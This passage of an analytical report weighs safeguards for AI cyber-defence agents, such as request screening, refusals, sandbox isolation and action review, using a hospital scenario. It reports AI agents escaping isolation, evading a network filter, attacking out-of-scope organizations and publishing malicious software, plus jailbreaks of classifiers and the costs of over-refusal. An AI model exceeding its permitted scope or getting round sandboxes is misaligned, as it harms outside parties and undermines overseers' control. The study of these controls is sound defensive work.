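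The scenarios probably matter more. OpenAI modelled its honeypots on the Hugging Face incident and had used lessons from that incident in its approach to Astra's safety. Astra may have learned to avoid that kind of shortcut without learning to avoid out-of-scope attacks in general. The versions tested may also have differed.

OpenAI's zero is also less certain than it looks, because the announcement doesn't give the number of runs. When an event doesn't occur in *n* independent runs, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, or about 3% for 100 runs.

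AISI's result gives the hospital a reason not to loosen an agent's permissions just because a new model did well on its developer's alignment tests. A more capable model could exceed its instructions slightly less often and still do more damage, because more of its attempts would succeed.

### Other incidents

Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that three Anthropic models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model) had breached three real organizations during cybersecurity evaluations. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems. The evaluations were misconfigured, so these look like failures to set up the boundary correctly, whereas OpenAI's agents got through their boundary by finding unknown flaws.

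OpenAI's isolation failed again on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and paused other work with its most capable models. The harm was much smaller than in July, but the isolation failed even though OpenAI had spent the intervening weeks tightening its network controls. Closing the routes that agents have already used doesn't guarantee that there are no others.

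Other cases include incidents with Meta and Google models during tests by Irregular and one involving a Medicare portal. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent testing firm disclosed incidents on the same day as AISI. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

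### Why these cases don't compare the layers fairly

Isolation failed repeatedly in these incidents, but that doesn't show that developers should rely more on the model. In the Hugging Face attack and both AISI studies, the testers had switched off the classifiers, so request screening had no chance to fail and may look more reliable than it is.

The cases don't give clear evidence about isolation either, because the boundaries differed so much. Only OpenAI's agents defeated a control that was in place and meant to hold. Anthropic's evaluations were misconfigured, and AISI had left internet access open on purpose. Those two cases show that people can misconfigure or leave out a control. This is a serious weakness, but testing can often find it before the work starts.

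Published incidents are also a biased sample. When a sandbox works, an agent's attempt to escape usually ends with a refused connection, which companies rarely report publicly. The OpenAI incident is so well documented because it harmed another company. Less visible failures, such as an agent reading files it shouldn't, may be much more common.

Most of these agents were being tested on their ability to attack, so the rates don't apply to an agent that reads a hospital's logs and may never have a reason to leave its assigned machines. They are more relevant to jobs such as reproducing an exploit, where the agent has attack tools and may fail to break into its target.

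### An experiment that would compare them

A fair test would give the same agents the same defensive tasks and switch each control on and off separately. The hospital's three jobs would be reasonable tasks. Some versions should be solvable within the rules and others impossible, since agents seem to exceed their instructions most when a task is impossible. The simulated hospital should also contain out-of-scope systems that would help the agent finish.

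Four controls could vary:

- **Request screening**, on or off.
- **Trained refusals**, using two versions of one model, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber.
- **Isolation and permissions**, tight or loose.
- **Action review**, on or off.

This gives 16 combinations. Researchers could then see how much each control adds and whether two controls stop the same runs. If screening and action review catch the same bad actions, using both adds little protection and probably adds false refusals.

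The experiment would need many runs. To detect a change in the rate of out-of-scope actions from *p*₁ to *p*₂, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding a real difference, the number of runs with the control on, and again with it off, is roughly:

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The overall rate in AISI's July runs was 8%. Detecting a fall to 4% would take about 550 runs with a control on and 550 with it off. Each of the four controls is on in half of the 16 combinations, so the same 1,100 runs can test all four, at about 69 runs per combination. Measuring how the controls interact would take considerably more runs.

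When agents work together, researchers should count them as one run. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face influenced one another, so they are closer to one observation than to 700.

They would also have to measure how much work gets done. An agent that refuses the first step never exceeds its instructions, but it doesn't help the hospital either. Suppose that, in 100 runs each, strict screening allows 10 completed jobs and no out-of-scope attacks, while tight permissions allow 80 completed jobs and 2 attacks. Each measure alone would favour a different control. Publishing both figures, along with the severity of each attack and how long people took to notice it, would let the hospital decide which result it prefers.

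The simulated sandboxes should contain realistic mistakes. A perfectly configured one would probably do very well, but the incidents suggest that real sandboxes have forgotten routes and flawed supporting services. A separate team could set up the environments as a typical customer would, without knowing what the researchers hope to find.

Everything should run in a closed simulation with no connection to real organizations, as in AISI's September study. This protects outsiders, but a model that recognizes the simulation may take more or fewer liberties than it would on a real network. Researchers could check for this by reading the agents' reasoning and varying how realistic the environment looks.

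OpenAI partly ran this experiment when it compared models with and without Codex's production setup, but it changed several things at once and ran the comparison alone. AISI may be better placed to run the rest of the experiment. It could start by repeating its September simulation with OpenAI's classifiers on, and then with the classifiers off and Auto-review on.

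## Weighing the two approaches: when to interrupt the model and when to limit its actions

Irregular's *Navigating Dual-Use*, a guide to refusal policy, argues that any policy will produce both false refusals and missed misuse. The right balance between these errors depends on how common attackers are, how much harm they do, and what else they could use.

### When blocking is worth its cost

Blocking a type of request pays when the harm it prevents is greater than the cost to legitimate users:

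*q*(1 − *m*)(1 − *s*)*H* > (1 − *q*)*fC*

- *q* is the share of requests that are malicious.
- *m* is the share of malicious requests that the filter misses.
- *s* is the share of blocked attackers who get equal help elsewhere.
- *H* is the average harm of a successful misuse.
- *f* is the share of legitimate requests that the filter wrongly blocks.
- *C* is the average cost of a false refusal.

In the earlier example of a million requests, 0.1% were malicious, and the filter missed 5% of those and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest. If half of the blocked attackers get equal help elsewhere, blocking is worthwhile only when *H* exceeds about 42 times *C*. If a false refusal costs a defender $50 in lost time, the average misuse must do more than about $2,100 of damage. This calculation treats every malicious request that gets through as a successful attack. Many would fail for other reasons, so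 the real threshold is higher.

The next table changes one value at a time. All of the values are illustrative.

| Change to the example | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|
| None | 42 × *C* |
| The filter misses 1% of malicious requests, not 5% | 40 × *C* |
| The filter wrongly blocks 0.2% of legitimate requests, not 2% | 4.2 × *C* |
| 99% of blocked attackers get equal help elsewhere, not 50% | 2,100 × *C* |
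| 0.001% of requests are malicious, not 0.1% | 4,200 × *C* |

Catching more attackers barely changes the result, because the filter already catches nearly all of them. The result depends far more on what attackers can get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks reflects this. In one example, a jailbreak gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

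Providers adjust their filters between models. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic expected the classifiers on Claude Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The classifiers let Opus 5 look for vulnerabilities in source code but still block exploit generation and penetration testing. Anthropic says it avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks, so a harmful request that the classifiers miss should do less harm than it would on Fable 5. If false refusals also fell by 85%, from 2% to 0.3%, the threshold in the example would drop from 42 to about 6. But some of the eliminated interventions may have been correct, and SecurityWeek doesn't report how many.

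### What changes for verified users

The last row of the table gives the main argument for relaxing refusals for verified users. If identity checks reduce the malicious share to one request in 100,000, ordinary screening is worth keeping only when *H* exceeds about 4,200 times *C*. At $50 per false refusal, the average misuse would have to cause more than about $210,000 of damage. Below that, screening mostly interrupts users the provider already trusts.

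Defenders with reduced safeguards can also do a lot of useful work. According to Help Net Security, partners in Project Glasswing used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software, and more than 33,000 of the combined total were critical or high severity. These are Anthropic's figures, and ETV Bharat notes that the partners' total comes from only 33 reports. The figures also don't show how many of these flaws the partners would have found with ordinary safeguards on.

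The argument depends heavily on the checks working as well as assumed. In the earlier example of 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers applying for access, five attackers got through, or about 0.05% of approved users. If malicious requests make up the same share of the tier's requests, the threshold falls from 4,200 to about 80. Attackers also have a reason to seek out the less restricted tier. If ten times as many applied and the checks still approved 5% of them, the threshold would fall to about 8, well below the figure for the public. A provider that relaxes its screening should therefore keep estimating the malicious share within the tier after launch, because it may change.

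The other values may change too. An attacker can do more damage with a model trained to refuse less, which raises *H*. If no open-weight model can match that model, *s* also falls. Both changes strengthen the case for keeping some restrictions on the most capable models, even for verified users.

The inequality doesn't account for agents that exceed their instructions, and identity checks don't stop them. This risk may be higher with verified users, because they give their agents more offensive work. The low value of *q* is a reason to relax screening for these users, but not permissions or isolation.

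### Rare catastrophes and skilled attackers

*H* is an average, so a few extreme cases can dominate it. Linder and colleagues describe cyber harm as highly skewed, with a small fraction of attacks causing a disproportionate share of the damage. Suppose 999 of every 1,000 successful misuses cause $1,000 of damage each and the other causes $10 million. The average is about $11,000, well above the $2,100 needed to justify blocking. Without the extreme case, the average would be $1,000, too low to justify it.

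With the $210,000 threshold for verified users, the extreme case would have to cause about $210 million of damage. Some misuse could be that serious. Linder and colleagues give the example of someone asking an agent to delay a hospital's switch to emergency power if that person's account is no longer active. They rate this request as potentially catastrophic because patients could die. An employee who expects to be fired could send it from a properly verified account, so the identity check would correctly identify them but would not stop the request.

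This is a good reason to keep a narrow set of blocks in every tier. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic blocks the deployment of ransomware in real time even under Red Team Access. Such blocks should hinder few legitimate users, since few need a model to deploy ransomware. On Daybreak Blue, OpenAI relies on trained refusals and monitoring instead.

False refusals can also have extreme costs. If one false refusal in 1,000 stalls the response to a live break-in and costs $100,000, the average cost per false refusal rises from $50 to about $150, and the public threshold rises from $2,100 to about $6,300. A provider can justify almost any policy by counting only the worst attacks or only the worst refusals.

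Averages can also overstate the benefit of blocking, because the attackers who do the most damage are probably also the best at finding other tools. Suppose nine in ten attackers are novices who each do 1 unit of harm, and 40% of those blocked find equal help elsewhere. The other one in ten are experts who each do 100 units, and 90% of those blocked find equal help elsewhere. Multiplying the average harm by the average share of attackers who find no equal help suggests that a successful block prevents about 6 units of harm. Calculating the two groups separately gives only about 1.5.

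Experts are less able to switch to another model when only the closed model can do what they need. Strict refusals are therefore likely to prevent the most harm on the newest models and the hardest offensive tasks.

### The case for strict refusals by default

Anthropic gave the fullest defence of strict defaults when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026. It wrote that releasing a model with Mythos-level cyber capabilities to everyone would require very robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. Safeguards had to be strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work. Anthropic considered Fable 5's safeguards strong but admitted they were imprecise.

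The realistic alternative to such a filter may be no public release, as with Mythos 5. Anthropic says it accepted more false refusals on Fable 5 so that it could make the model's other capabilities widely available. A programmer or translator gains a better model. By this comparison, a false refusal does almost no harm, because a defender whose request is blocked is no worse off than if Anthropic had released nothing.

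Anthropic was even stricter in biology. It launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate researchers, because misuse could be catastrophic. If the worst outcome is bad enough, a provider doesn't need a precise estimate of how many attackers there are.

A wide safety margin, where the filter blocks many harmless requests along with the dangerous ones, also provides some protection when the filter fails. Most jailbreaks unlock only one kind of behaviour, so an attacker who gets slightly past the filter may reach only something harmless. The same jailbreak could yield an exploit if the filter were more permissive.

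Mistakes in the strict direction are also easier to reverse. A provider can loosen a filter once it has studied the false refusals, as Anthropic did with Opus 5, but it can't recall an exploit that an attacker has already copied. And a strict default doesn't require the provider to verify users' identities, so an attacker can't get around it with a stolen identity document.

This argument is strong when a new model can do things no other available model can. It weakens once the provider can verify defenders, because the alternative is then controlled access rather than no release. Anthropic seems to agree, since it planned to block high-risk dual-use work on Fable 5 only until it could better limit access to "known good actors". The argument is weaker still for log analysis and other work where attackers have good substitutes.

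The margin can also cause problems. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers' bypass reached only requests inside the margin, yet it led to Fable 5's suspension. A wider margin will lead to more bypasses that reach nothing dangerous, and outsiders may not be able to tell them from serious failures.

### What a second control adds

Providers and customers can also use several controls together. Suppose one control misses 5% of harmful actions and another misses 2%. If they fail independently, both miss only 0.1%. But if a single cause disables both of them 1% of the time, the joint rate is about 1.1%:

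0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.02 ≈ 0.011

The shared cause accounts for about nine-tenths of the joint failures. Adding a third control that misses 10% of harmful actions, but also fails when the shared cause occurs, would reduce the joint failure rate from 1.1% to just over 1%. Making the shared cause half as frequent would reduce it to about 0.6%. The package service in the Hugging Face incident was a shared cause.

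Trained refusals and request screening may share a weakness too, because both depend on the wording of the conversation. A request disguised well enough to get past the model may also get past the classifier, but its wording doesn't affect a network rule. At the hospital, three controls that look independent would share a weakness if one administrator could edit the agent's permissions, approve its plans and erase its logs.

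Multiplying the miss rates also works only if both controls can stop the harm. If a criminal wants the text of an exploit, a network rule around the agent misses every time, so adding it to a filter that misses 5% leaves the combined miss rate at 5%. A long list of safeguards may therefore include only one that works against a particular danger.

Layers also add false refusals. Two filters that independently block 2% and 1% of legitimate requests together block almost 3%. This is one reason to put screening and identity checks only in front of the dangerous tasks.

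### Where the organizations disagree

Almost nobody in this debate wants to remove every safeguard. The main disagreement is over who should be able to stop the work.

| Organization | What it favours | Who would set the limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No screening for approved defenders, with controls on the agent's actions | OpenAI decides who gets access; the customer sets much of the agent's scope |
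| Anthropic | Access tiers, plus products that return only finished results | Mostly Anthropic |
| Hugging Face | Commercial models, with a tested self-hosted model in reserve | The provider normally; the customer when using the reserve model |
| Cisco Talos | Models whose safeguards the customer controls | The customer |
| Scale AI | Models that reason better about intent, and platforms that pass on proof of authorization | The provider, using information from outside the prompt |

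OpenAI argues that defenders have less and less time to prepare, because attackers will increasingly use AI at great speed, sometimes without human direction. It says wide access for defenders is worth the added risk from misuse and misalignment. As evidence, it reports using GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine that an attacker could combine, and over 400 flaws that could let someone gain higher privileges in a popular operating system. OpenAI doesn't report how many of these the less permissive Sol would have found. On one of its exploit development tests, Sol did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber at the standard length.

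Anthropic's combination of tiers and finished results serves both specialists and companies without them. It is cautious and probably suits most customers, but it gives Anthropic a lot of power over specialists, and losing some or all access during an incident would be awkward for them. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a participant's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. In its developer console, an organization that exceeds the user limit for a higher tier also loses the programme's access in every workspace until it corrects this.

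Cisco Talos objects to this dependence, which it contrasts with "operational sovereignty", an organization's final say over what its AI may do. It warns that a provider can change a policy or quietly update a model and break a customer's defensive work overnight. It also says that state-sponsored groups banned from leading commercial models moved to self-hosted ones, though it gives no figures. If most of them did, *s* is high for the most dangerous attackers. But Cisco Talos accepts that a provider's guardrails may be welcome for restraining agents.

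Hugging Face treats a self-hosted model more as a backup. Its advice reduces the harm from a false refusal without requiring providers to drop or change their safeguards, which makes it the easiest advice for a large company to follow. For a small hospital, a contract with an incident response firm that already has such a model may be more realistic.

Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI want to make refusals more accurate. They call for safeguards that analyse intent, which seems to conflict with Linder and colleagues' advice to ignore a user's stated purpose. Campbell's team narrows the gap by proposing that platforms treat authorization as a signal from the system and not just as text in a prompt. The hospital's platform could, for example, give the model a protected record of which forty machines the responder may change. Campbell's team also wants developers to measure both kinds of error.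 But better accuracy wouldn't necessarily lead to fewer restrictions. In the example above, cutting false refusals to 0.2% lowers the threshold to 4.2, which makes blocking easier to justify.

Much of the disagreement arises because false refusals and misuse harm different parties. If the hospital controlled every safeguard, it would suffer the full effect of a false refusal but almost none of the harm if its exploit leaked and a criminal used it on someone else. The provider is in roughly the opposite position. It loses little when a filter delays the hospital, but it may lose its reputation or, temporarily, its product if an attacker misuses the model. Neither has much reason to weigh both risks fairly.

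This suggests dividing the controls by who would be harmed. Customers should have the main say when the harm is likely to fall on their own systems, as when an agent deletes the wrong files, because they know which machines matter and will bear the consequences. Providers should keep a say when the harm is likely to fall on people outside the customer's organisation who never agreed to the risk. OpenAI and Anthropic already do some of this in their programmes, though both still interrupt work whose risks fall mainly on the customer.

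### The hospital's three requests

For decoding the malware, isolation matters most because the main danger is that the malware escapes into the hospital's own network. Blocking the request would achieve little, because the malware's author already knows what the program does and an open-weight model did similar work for Hugging Face. Even Anthropic's strict policy for Fable 5 describes this work as having "little-to-no chance for abuse".

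The best objection is that the person asking may have written the malware and want to know why it crashes or how antivirus software recognizes it. The same policy prohibits debugging malware and helping it avoid detection, and both can begin with an innocent-sounding request for an explanation. A provider could explain what the program does but refuse to change it. The malware's author might still learn something, but could probably get the same information from a model without a provider's screening.

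Access control matters most when the task is reproducing the exploit, because the exploit would work against other organizations and the hospital's sandbox can't stop someone from copying it. It is therefore reasonable to restrict this work for the public by default and make an exception for verified defenders. The replica server, which protects the live systems from the agent, is second in importance.

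But the hospital may not need an exploit. It could run a version scanner, which the default model in OpenAI's demonstration offered in place of an exploit, and patch every server the scanner identified. For most servers this would be quicker and safer than building an exploit. This approach fails if the intruder used an unpublished flaw, for which no scanner exists, or if the vulnerable software runs on a medical device that staff can't update and would rather not switch off. The hospital should start with the scanner and ask for the exploit only if the scan results aren't enough to decide what to do.

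When the agent removes the attacker's foothold, its permissions and the approved list of changes matter most. An attacker gains little from learning how to delete a scheduled task, so neither a refusal nor an identity check prevents much harm. A mistake would harm the hospital, and only its staff know which programs belong on the forty machines.

The serious objection to these limits is that they slow the response. An automated intruder could regain access while two people are still reading the list. The hospital could approve some reversible steps in advance, such as letting the agent disconnect an infected office computer, while still requiring approval for any machine involved in patient care. Staff would have to decide which machines belong in each group before an attack, and update the groups as wards move equipment.
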